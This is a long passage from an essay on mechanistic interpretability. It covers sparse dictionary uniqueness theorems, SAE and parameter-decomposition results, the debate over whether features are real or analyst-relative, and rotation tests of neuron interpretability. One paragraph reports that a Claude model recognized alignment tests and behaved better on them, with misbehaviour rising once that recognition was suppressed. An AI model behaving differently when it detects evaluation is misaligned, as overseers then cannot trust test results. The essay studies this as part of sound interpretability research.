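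Interpretability researchers face a harder problem, because they don't know A either. No method can determine the order or scale of its columns, since doubling a column and halving its entry in every code leaves the rebuilt data unchanged. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that under certain conditions, including some on any rival dictionary, the data determine everything else about A. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed the conditions on the rival. If A passes the spark test and the data include k + 1 random samples for every possible combination of k features, then any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the data with k-sparse codes is the same as A, apart from order and scale.

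When k = 1, the proof is short. Each activation vector lies on the line of a single feature, so any other dictionary that fits the data must have a column on each of the n lines. It has only n columns, so each must lie on a different line, and the two dictionaries match.

This is the strongest argument for hidden features, because any method that succeeds must find the same directions, whatever algorithm it uses. It also shows that "feature" can be defined exactly without reference to what people find readable. However, the theorem's conditions are hard to meet.

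One is the amount of data. The number of samples in the theorem is

$$(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$$

The theorem's sufficient sample size is 135 for 10 features with 2 active, but about 3 × 10³⁴ for 10,000 features with 10 active. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, since this number is not a minimum. Lack of variety is the more serious problem, because many combinations of features never occur in text. For example, a passage cannot be in French without being in a human language.

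The activations must also be exact sums of fixed directions. Shi and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found days of the week, months and years arranged in circles in language models. A few separate directions describe a circle poorly, although correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle. Every input must also be truly sparse, and the method must find a dictionary that rebuilds the data with sparse enough codes. But SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and gradient descent can stop short of the best solution.

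The theorem covers only dictionaries of the same size, so it takes the number of features as given, but nobody knows that number for a real layer. With spare columns, an analyst can add the diagonal column to the French-and-dog dictionary and describe the same data differently.

### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

An SAE doesn't search directly for the sparsest exact codes, so researchers have tried to prove that SAEs themselves can recover the features. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2025 for a variant of the SAE, assuming a particular statistical model of how features generate activations. Shi and colleagues note that applying the result to a trained network requires showing that the network's activations satisfy the proof's assumptions.

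*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) summarizes two other results that depend on such strict assumptions. Tang and colleagues analyzed an approximate version of the loss that holds when features are sparse enough, and found that only the true features minimize it. Cui and colleagues proved recovery for extremely sparse features whose directions never have a positive overlap. Ruling out positive overlaps also rules out most superposition, because d dimensions can hold at most 2d such directions. A space of 1,000 dimensions could then hold at most 2,000 features, compared with 22,000 when small positive overlaps are allowed.

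Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 loss, without assuming how the data arose. Sparse features that vary independently meet these conditions easily, but an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another latent is.

A change to the French-and-dog example shows why. Suppose that only French texts mention dogs, so the layer produces the points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The true features are still "French" and "dog". As before, a latent along the diagonal lowers the L1 penalty for the point (1,1) from 2 to 1.41. Since every text that mentions a dog is in French, this latent can now replace the dog latent, and the SAE can still rebuild every point exactly. An SAE that minimizes the loss therefore learns "French without a dog" and "French with a dog" instead of the true features, and more data or better training would not change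 this.

Nested concepts like this are common in language, and they worry me more than the sample count does. Dorrell gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as text. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, while a larger one has separate latents for its digits and letters. This doesn't show that the network lacks a general base64 feature, because splitting the latent would lower the loss whether or not the network had one.

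Dorrell also checked real SAEs against the conditions. The SAEs passed on their training data, and failed increasingly as the data differed more from it. So training seems to get near an optimum, but only for the text used in training. These results support a limited form of the hidden-feature view, in which SAEs can recover sparse features that vary independently but will distort nested ones.

### Looking for the parts in the weights

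A network's weights determine how it computes, and its activations are the results. If the network has natural parts, they might be easier to find in the weights than in the activations. In parameter decomposition, researchers try to write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which the network needs for any one input.

The first version (Braun et al., 2025) recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including mechanisms in superposition. It used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered, but such estimates are often poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with a direct test that removes pieces at random and checks whether the output changes. Goodfire reports that in a toy model with five true directions, the method used five of its 20 available pieces and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

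Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent that reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

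A separate network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent for each token, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1, so one with importance 1 is unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be kept, scaled down or removed. The output has to stay nearly the same both when these numbers are random and when an optimizer picks them to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the important subcomponents few and rarely needed.

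This rule is meant to prevent the kind of splitting seen in SAEs. Suppose the network has one mechanism, and a decomposition replaces it with two copies, one for French texts and one for English. On a French text, the English copy supposedly has no importance, so the test can switch it on. The mechanism's contribution then doubles and the output changes. The split therefore fails the test, even though the French copy alone would have rebuilt the output perfectly.

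In practice, the number of active subcomponents stayed nearly constant. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. With transcoders, SAE-like networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, the count grew with the size of the dictionary. The exact number of active subcomponents still depends on the definition of "active", and counting every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million gives 9,972 for the main decomposition.

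Some of these parts span several components of the architecture. For example, one pair of subcomponents works across several attention heads to make the model attend to recent tokens. An analyst who treated each head as a unit would have missed this.

Other results are less encouraging. When the model ran with only the subcomponents marked as important, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output moderately, and a 320-step search changed it drastically. Some subcomponents also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of their input, so polysemantic units had not disappeared.

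The most important problem is that the parts themselves varied between runs, even though their number was stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model again with a different seed and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions, but only 0.28 for whole subcomponents, where both directions have to match. Before training, these values were 0.13 and 0.01, so the agreement is real but weak. Ordinary transcoders reached 0.81 for their directions.

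Bushnaq and colleagues set out to find a network's true mechanisms, but they doubt that there is only one set. They think there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all faithful to the network, and say that the same may be true of dictionary learning.

### What the view predicts

If a layer has one sparse description, successful runs with different seeds should return the same directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, in synthetic data, the features that reappeared across runs were also the ones that matched the true features. But agreement alone would not prove recovery, because every good run in the nested French-and-dog example finds the same wrong pair of latents.

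The number of useful latents should also stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Extra latents should stay unused or duplicate existing ones, like the fifteen spare pieces in the toy model. Continued growth would count against the view, unless the method is known to split single features of the network into several. That exception makes the view hard to refute, since a defender can blame any failure on the method. The test would be fairer if researchers named a method they trusted before seeing its results.

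Finally, trained networks should look different from networks with random weights, which have not learned any features. However, text is already sparse before it reaches a network. A random layer mixes together the information about which words are present, and an SAE might separate it again. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random layer even makes every "A and B" combination of its inputs readable. Latents for single words or simple combinations would therefore be weak evidence about what training does, so the prediction is best tested on features that take more computation to build.

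## The view that interpretability describes the decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different sets of parts describe a network equally well. If so, an interpretability score describes the network together with the set of parts the analyst chose, not the network alone.

The case for this view starts from the score S(N; ℓ, D, X, E, T, τ), where the analyst supplies the decomposition D. To treat S as a property of the network N alone, researchers need a rule that derives D from N. One such rule is to read the neurons. The nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes, but that is no reason to expect the neurons to be readable. Another rule is to use whatever dictionary a good sparse method finds, but that dictionary depends on its size and on the loss, and in the nested French-and-dog example the loss favours the wrong latents. People who hold this third view, whom I will call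 relativists, conclude that picking a rule is one more choice the analyst makes.

### Three claims that need separate support

Relativists can mean at least three things:

- dependence: scores change with the decomposition even when the network stays the same;
- pluralism: no decomposition is uniquely correct;
- instrumentalism: a decomposition can be more or less useful, but there is no further fact about the network for it to get right.

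The dependence of interpretability on the decomposition is easy to show and undisputed, but it doesn't establish pluralism. The sharpness of a photograph depends on the focus, yet one setting is right for a given subject. Researchers who believe in hidden features similarly explain the low scores of neurons as the result of choosing the wrong decomposition. To establish pluralism, a relativist has to produce different decompositions that do equally well by every standard both sides accept.

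Pluralism doesn't establish instrumentalism either. A road map and a geological map divide the same valley differently, and neither is the only correct map, but each can be wrong about the valley. An instrumentalist has to show that decompositions of a network can't be wrong in this way and can be compared only by their usefulness.

### Smith's argument against a complete list of features

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it a core working assumption of the field that features are the basic components of neural networks. Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against a strong form of this assumption in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

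Smith distinguishes two versions of the idea that networks represent features as directions. The weak version, which Smith thinks the evidence supports well, is that networks represent many features this way. The strong version is that everything the network computes with is such a direction. Researchers often add the claim that each direction stands for one concept a person can understand in isolation. Together, the strong version and this added claim imply that a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely. Smith points out that researchers already rely on the added claim when they rank latents by how readable their activations are, as most interpretability scores do.

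Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple but could be a compound of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler. A method can also split a network's representations too finely. For example, if a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes, a large enough dictionary could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination.

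Some parts of a computation may not correspond to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. If a network had a counter, anyone who understood the procedure would understand its role, but a scorer looking for a shared property of the texts that activate it would probably find none. The low score would then result more from the choice of test than from the counter being hard to interpret.

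Smith's last argument, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search through many possible continuations favoured that move. The preference is real, but there may be no single place in the program that represents the reason for it.

These arguments support different conclusions. The dog example supports pluralism, at least about concepts. The coloured shapes example does not, because Smith assumes that the six directions are the true ones, so a method that returns nine is wrong. The counter and the chess program show that a list of readable features could be incomplete, but the network can still compute its outputs in one definite way even if the list is incomplete.

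Smith accepts that many directions with clear roles exist, and none of this amounts to instrumentalism. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong". Smith also calls one objection there fatal to versions of the view the essay criticizes that require readable features. The objection is that if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how the feature understands the concept still has to be explained.

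### A small network with thousands of explanations

A relativist who wants to establish pluralism needs actual cases in which explanations are equally good. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but use different intermediate results.

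The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when they run alone, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

This number makes the problem look worse than it is, because two circuits that can each produce the correct output alone don't necessarily conflict. The network may contain both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs "A or B". If a researcher removes either unit, the output is still correct, so A and B each pass the test alone. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them, since they are the same size.

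A further experiment does distinguish the explanations. When X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A, leaving only the explanation with both units.

Méloux and colleagues also used interventions of this kind to search for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of either of two candidate algorithms for XOR. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. These matches are much better evidence for pluralism than the 45,543 readings because they passed a test that settles the two-unit example.

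Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. But networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform far more tasks than that, so the counts for tiny networks may not carry over to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show that it does.

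The definition of "incompatible" is also broad. Two explanations count as incompatible if they give different algorithms or if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network with a backup copy of one mechanism would therefore have incompatible explanations, although most people would say that it has two copies. It is harder to dismiss the cases where two different algorithms match the network.

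### Judging a decomposition by its uses

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn partly different latents. They conclude that researchers should view these latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

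But they also attribute the differences to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima where training can get stuck. There may therefore be one dictionary that is better than all the others and that training rarely reaches. Disagreement between runs shows that the method does not reliably find a unique answer, but it does not rule one out.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed a different standard for judging such methods. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The team now regrets this, since nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be or what reducing it would make possible.

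The team learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. However, SAEs helped researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a person or thing.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on existing alignment tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. Researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

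Google DeepMind therefore wants to judge even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". This is advice about how to do research, though it may sound like instrumentalism. The team does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed, and some of its tasks test understanding directly, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. If subtracting a direction changes a model's behaviour as predicted, the researchers have also learned something about the model.

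The task results support a modest form of pluralism, in which the best decomposition may depend on the purpose, because a method can be good for exploring a model but poor for classifying its inputs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post criticizing the proposal, objects that researchers who focus on task metrics may stop trying to understand the model.

### What changes with the axes and what does not

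A score that depends on an analyst's choice can still be about the network, although some relativists might infer otherwise. Coordinates in geometry also depend on a choice. When the analyst rotates the axes of the French-and-dog layer, the points for a French text and a text about a dog get new coordinates, but once the axes are fixed, the coordinates are facts about the points. The distance between the points is an invariant, meaning that it stays the same, at 1.41, whichever axes the analyst uses.

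No formula converts a layer's interpretability score on its neurons into its score on SAE latents, although a simple one converts coordinates from one set of axes to another. A score is therefore hard to use without knowing which decomposition it was measured on.

Still, researchers can construct invariants from scores. With the text, explainer, test and threshold fixed, let S(N; R) be the score of a layer after the analyst rotates its axes by R, and take the highest score that any rotation achieves:

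$$S^{*}(N) = \max_{R}\, S(N;\, R)$$

For the French-and-dog layer, S* is 1. If an engineer rotates the weights, the score on the new network's axes drops to 0, but S* stays 1 because the analyst can rotate the axes back. The average score over all rotations also stays the same. For MLP neurons, reordering and rescaling leave even the ordinary score unchanged.

But there are now several invariants. A layer could score 0.3 on its neurons and 0.8 on its best rotation, and both numbers would be facts about the network. "How interpretable is this layer?" would have no single answer until someone specified which score they meant. The analyst can't avoid this choice by taking the maximum score over every possible dictionary, because a large enough dictionary can give each activation vector its own latent, with a description that fits one passage.

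*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to keep explanations objective despite such choices. Researchers would first state which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. No combination of these is right for every purpose, but once researchers have chosen one, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem" whose answer depends on the network. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them.

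### Dennett's test for real patterns

Instrumentalists could reply that even an objective answer to a chosen question only measures usefulness. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test of what there could be beyond usefulness. The paper is mainly about whether beliefs are real, but the test begins with a picture of 900 black or white dots. Each of its ten rows alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, except where random noise has changed a dot.

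Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the rule and a list of exceptions. An efficient list takes about 70 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, about 730 if 25% are wrong, and about 900 if 50% are wrong, at which point the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

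Observers notice different patterns, but their interests don't determine whether a description is shorter. An SAE passes the test if it allows a shorter description of a layer's activations, counting the dictionary and the remaining errors. Many decompositions would fail, which is a problem for instrumentalists because they have to explain why. Dennett makes a similar point about astrology, noting that people have become rich by selling its patterns to others but not by betting on them.

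The test is incomplete for networks because a pattern in the activations may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Researchers therefore also run their methods on networks with random weights.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defends a stronger realism with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, a theory's repeated success would be a miracle unless the things it describes were real. But when two incompatible explanations both succeed, as in the XOR network, the argument supports both equally.

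Relativists can make the same reply to Dennett, who agrees with much of it. In one of his examples, Jones bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both make money. Similarly, one analyst may prefer a small dictionary with a large error, while another may prefer a large dictionary with a small error.

Dennett also imagines two accounts of one person's beliefs that predict behaviour reliably over the long run but disagree about important cases. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rivals to Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, since two temperature scales never make different predictions. He holds that both accounts could describe equally real patterns, and that the choice between them would be up to the observer. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which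 applies Dennett's idea to linguistic structure in neural networks, also expresses doubt that interpretability research will give a clear answer about which algorithms are the real ones.

The nested French-and-dog layer, where only French texts mention dogs, gives an example of such a tie. The first dictionary has the features "French" and "dog", and the second has "French without a dog" and "French with a dog". Both rebuild every point exactly and distinguish the same three kinds of text. A message naming the kind of text is equally long with either dictionary, so compression gives no reason to choose one over the other. The L1 penalty is lower for the second dictionary, but the analyst chose that penalty.

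An English text about a dog could distinguish the two dictionaries. If the layer produces (0, 1), the first dictionary can reconstruct the point with its dog latent, while the second would need a negative activation, which an SAE with ReLU cannot produce. A realist would take this as evidence that "French" and "dog" were the network's features all along. A relativist could answer that if such texts never occur outside the experiment, both dictionaries remain equally good descriptions of the network in ordinary use.

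## Whether neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary directions

A rotation test checks whether a layer's neurons are easier to describe than random directions. The researcher scores the layer along its neuron axes, rotates the axes randomly, and scores it again, keeping the network, inputs and scoring rule the same. Any difference between the two scores comes only from the change of axes.

### Comparing the top images

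The best-known early comparison found no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a layer's activation vector φ(x) for each image x in a held-out set and picked the images with the highest value on one unit. They then did the same for a random direction v, ranking the images by

$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

which is the projection of the activation vector onto v. They tried this on a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Single units and random directions both produced groups of images that looked alike. One MNIST unit picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in its individual units.

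The French-and-dog layer shows why top examples are weak evidence. Here are its two original axes and its two rotated axes, each with the label an analyst would write after seeing only the texts with the highest values.

| Axis | Texts with the highest value | Likely label | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | French only, both | "French" | nothing |
| b | dog only, both | "mentions a dog" | nothing |
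| a′ | both | "French text that mentions a dog" | French only and dog only also activate it |
| b′ | dog only | "mentions a dog, not in French" | French only pushes it below zero |

The analyst finds a clear label for all four axes and so sees no difference between the bases. The labels for a′ and b′ fail only on texts the analyst never looked at. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that such an analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain".

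Classifiers make the problem worse because they give similar activation vectors to images of the same class. Suppose the vectors for the ten digits form ten tight clusters. Whatever direction the researcher draws, the top images will all come from the cluster farthest along it, so they will look alike even if the direction plays no part in the network's computation.

The researchers also wrote the labels after seeing the images, and they accepted labels that joined two features with "or". They described one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and gave a random direction a similar label. Anyone labeling images this way will find something in common in most groups of ten digits.

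### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judge with a fixed list of concepts. Their image collection, Broden, has labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, so a researcher can check where in an image a unit responds as well as whether it does.

For each unit k, they found the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and highlighted the pixels above that value. They then compared the highlighted pixels, $M_k$, with the pixels labelled as concept c, $L_c$, across the whole collection:

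$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 when the two sets of pixels are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since a unit that highlights as many pixels as the concept covers can pass with an overlap of about 8% of those pixels.

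The layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten units that all detect lamps add only one to the score. People mostly agreed with the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, raters confirmed earlier human descriptions for 194 of the 256 units. They judged 71% of the automatic labels for those units to be descriptive, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

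Like the earlier test, this one uses only strong activations, but the union in the denominator also lowers a unit's score for missing parts of a concept. Suppose the four kinds of text in the French-and-dog layer are equally common, and each axis highlights the texts on which its value is highest. Axis a highlights exactly the French texts and scores 1 for "French". Axis a′ highlights only the French texts that mention a dog, which are half of the French texts, so it scores 0.5.

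Bau and colleagues used the score to test two explanations for interpretable units. The first, which they took from Szegedy and colleagues, is that concepts appear along most directions, so individual units are no easier to interpret than other directions. The second is that training aligns concepts with individual units. Rotating the axes should lower the score only if the second explanation is correct.

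They drew a random rotation Q of the 256 axes and applied it gradually to the layer's activations. The fractional rotation $Q^\alpha$ is no rotation at α = 0 and the full rotation at α = 1. In a plane, if Q turns the axes by 45 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns them by 22.5 degrees. The number of concepts with a detector fell as α grew, and at full rotation it was 80% lower than on the original axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, tested two networks and found a significant drop in both.

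Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the network's accuracy if the rotation is reversed exactly before the next step, with no nonlinearity in between. Bau and colleagues infer that a layer's interpretability is distinct from its power to classify, and that researchers have to measure it separately.

An 80% drop is strong evidence that not all directions are equally interpretable, at least for this layer and list of concepts. But it doesn't mean that 80% of the units lost their meaning. The count also falls if many rotated axes pass the test for the same few concepts, which could easily happen when every axis mixes all the units.

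The list of concepts also affects the result. If it included "French text that mentions a dog", axis a′ would score 1 instead of 0.5. Broden's list is mostly ordinary words for visible things, so the test measures whether units match that vocabulary better than random directions do. A unit or direction with a consistent meaning that isn't on the list fails the test.

### Whether separate networks and brains share axes

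Researchers can also test the axes without any descriptions. If the axes are arbitrary, separately trained networks should not be expected to share them. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed measures of how consistent axes are and applied them to brain recordings and to networks trained on natural sensory input. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

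Their matching procedure pairs each unit of a target system with the one axis of the source system that correlates with it most strongly on one set of inputs. The score is the average correlation of these pairs on new inputs. The researcher then rotates the source and repeats the matching. Suppose a second network also has a "French" unit, and the four kinds of text are equally common. Axis a correlates with that unit at 1, while a′ and b′ correlate with it at only 0.71 in absolute value.

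de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used this procedure on the residual streams of 12 language models. This is a hard case for the neuron view, because the architecture gives individual residual coordinates almost no special status. They compared one model, Pythia-160M, with the others on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs, including pairs with different architectures.

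They repeated the test with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The targets were voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, in the regions that respond to language. Rotating the models' axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. Every model did worse after rotation in both experiments. However, the correlations were very low even before rotation. Each voxel also contains a great many nerve cells, so matching a voxel doesn't mean that a model and a brain have the same neurons.

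If a source layer had 768 uncorrelated axes of equal variance, and one of them matched a target unit perfectly, a random rotation would spread that axis over all 768 and lower the best correlation from 1 to about 0.12. Models that fully shared their axes would show a drop of this size. The observed drop between models is about 8% of the starting value, so most of what these models share doesn't depend on their axes.

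Comparing the original axes with the best rotation gives the same impression. de Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that maximizes the match and tested it on new inputs. It beat the original axes for every model and target, by a wide margin except on the brain data. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". They report that, in Khosla and colleagues' results, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and the sensory parts of the brain.

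Training seems to produce most of the small preference for the original axes. de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random seed and the order of their training data. Before training, the original axes beat random ones by 0.003 on average, which is not distinguishable from zero. By the end of training, the gap was 0.014. They suggest that the optimizer Adam may lead a few MLP neurons to dominate some residual coordinates, which then behave like those neurons. This would fit Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, which predicts shared axes for MLP neurons but not for the residual stream.

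Shared axes are not necessarily interpretable, so de Varda and colleagues also tested how well the axes matched known linguistic properties. These included grammatical correctness, the endings of invented words, and ratings of how pleasant a word is or how strongly it relates to each sense. The original axes matched these properties better than random axes did, by 0.018 for grammar and up to 0.054 for the sensory ratings. For the emotion ratings, only 9 of the 12 models showed this advantage.

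### Neurons in the circuits of language models

MLP neurons are the better place to test the first view because the nonlinearity singles out their axes. In their study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with random directions when they analyse what the neurons compute. They report that a judge given a neuron's description can tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A baseline is essential because this result is evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than other directions only if random directions do worse with the same effort spent on describing them.

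*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares types of units by how many of each a model needs for a task. The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The researchers measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs.

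To find a circuit, they estimated how much each unit contributes to this preference, kept the k largest contributors, and replaced the activation of every other unit with its average. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the preference and ∅ means that every unit has its average value. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged only the circuit's units and checked that the preference disappeared.

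Earlier comparisons underrated neurons partly because they used the output of the MLP layer, after its second matrix, rather than the activations before that matrix. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

The symmetry argument predicts a difference in this direction. The layer's output is $W_2 h$, where $h$ holds the neurons' activations. Each neuron writes along its own column of $W_2$, and a typical column has nonzero entries in nearly every output coordinate. If a task depends on one neuron, a circuit of neurons needs one unit, but a circuit of output coordinates may need thousands. The output also goes straight into the residual stream, which an engineer could rotate to change the size of the circuit without changing the model's behavior, but the activations can't be rotated in this way.

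Arora and colleagues offer the same explanation as a hypothesis. Their comparison supports it but doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because activations and outputs are also at different points in the computation, and there are usually several times as many activations as outputs. A stricter test would rotate h at random, trace the circuit again and measure how much it grows.

They also compared neurons with latents from SAEs with eight times as many latents as the activation vectors have dimensions. The result depended on how they estimated each unit's contribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's estimated effect over several steps between two inputs, such as a singular and a plural sentence. With integrated gradients, circuits of latents were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. The second method, RelP, holds parts of the nonlinear steps fixed so that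 the effects add up as they would in a linear network. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness.

Two hundred neurons is a manageable number. At least for this task, that removes one common reason for training SAEs, the belief that a computation spreads over too many neurons for anyone to follow. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, whereas an SAE circuit may have to include the part of the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild. Arora and colleagues report supporting results beyond Llama, for two Gemma 2 models.

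But subject-verb agreement is a simple and very common pattern, and a model might devote neurons to it while spreading rarer knowledge across more neurons. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps and could change the answer by altering them. Such facts are closer to the kind of knowledge that superposition is supposed to mix together.

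A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Each of the 200 neurons might also serve unrelated functions on other texts, and the test would not detect this because it counts only the units that matter for one task.

### Why random directions are weak competition

Neurons have an advantage over random directions that has little to do with meaning. Imagine a neuron with the value 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its excess kurtosis, the measure of heavy tails used earlier for the residual stream, is about 95. Now take a random direction through a layer of 1,000 such neurons that fire independently. Its excess kurtosis is about

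$$95 \times \frac{3}{1002} \approx 0.3$$

which is close to the value of 0 for a bell curve. The neuron is clearly either on or off, while the random direction has a different middling value on almost every input. A scorer asked when the direction is "active" has to work with an arbitrary cutoff. Any sparse unit would beat it, including one that fires on an unrelated collection of texts.

The blog post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compares automatic interpretability scores for neurons, random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and latents learned by a sparse method. The latents had an advantage because each has a learned offset followed by a ReLU, which removes much of the noise by setting weak activations to zero. But even without the offset, the latents scored significantly higher than neurons and random directions.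 Of the 2,048 principal components, only about the first 30 were highly interpretable, and the rest were not noticeably more interpretable than neurons.

So neurons can pass the rotation test and still be less interpretable than another decomposition. In hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation almost never lands near a good basis, so neurons need to align only slightly with features to score higher. The layer imagined earlier, whose neurons score 0.3 and whose best rotation scores 0.8, would pass if random axes scored 0.1.

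De Varda and colleagues found that one rotation, fitted to all 16 of their linguistic tasks together, matched the tasks about as well as a separate rotation for each. This is weak evidence for a single correct basis, because the 16 tasks involve only 23 target properties and these models have hundreds of axes or more. If the properties lie along roughly perpendicular directions, a rotation can give each one its own axis and still leave most axes free to point anywhere. The evidence would be stronger if a rotation fitted to some properties also lined up with others not used to fit it.

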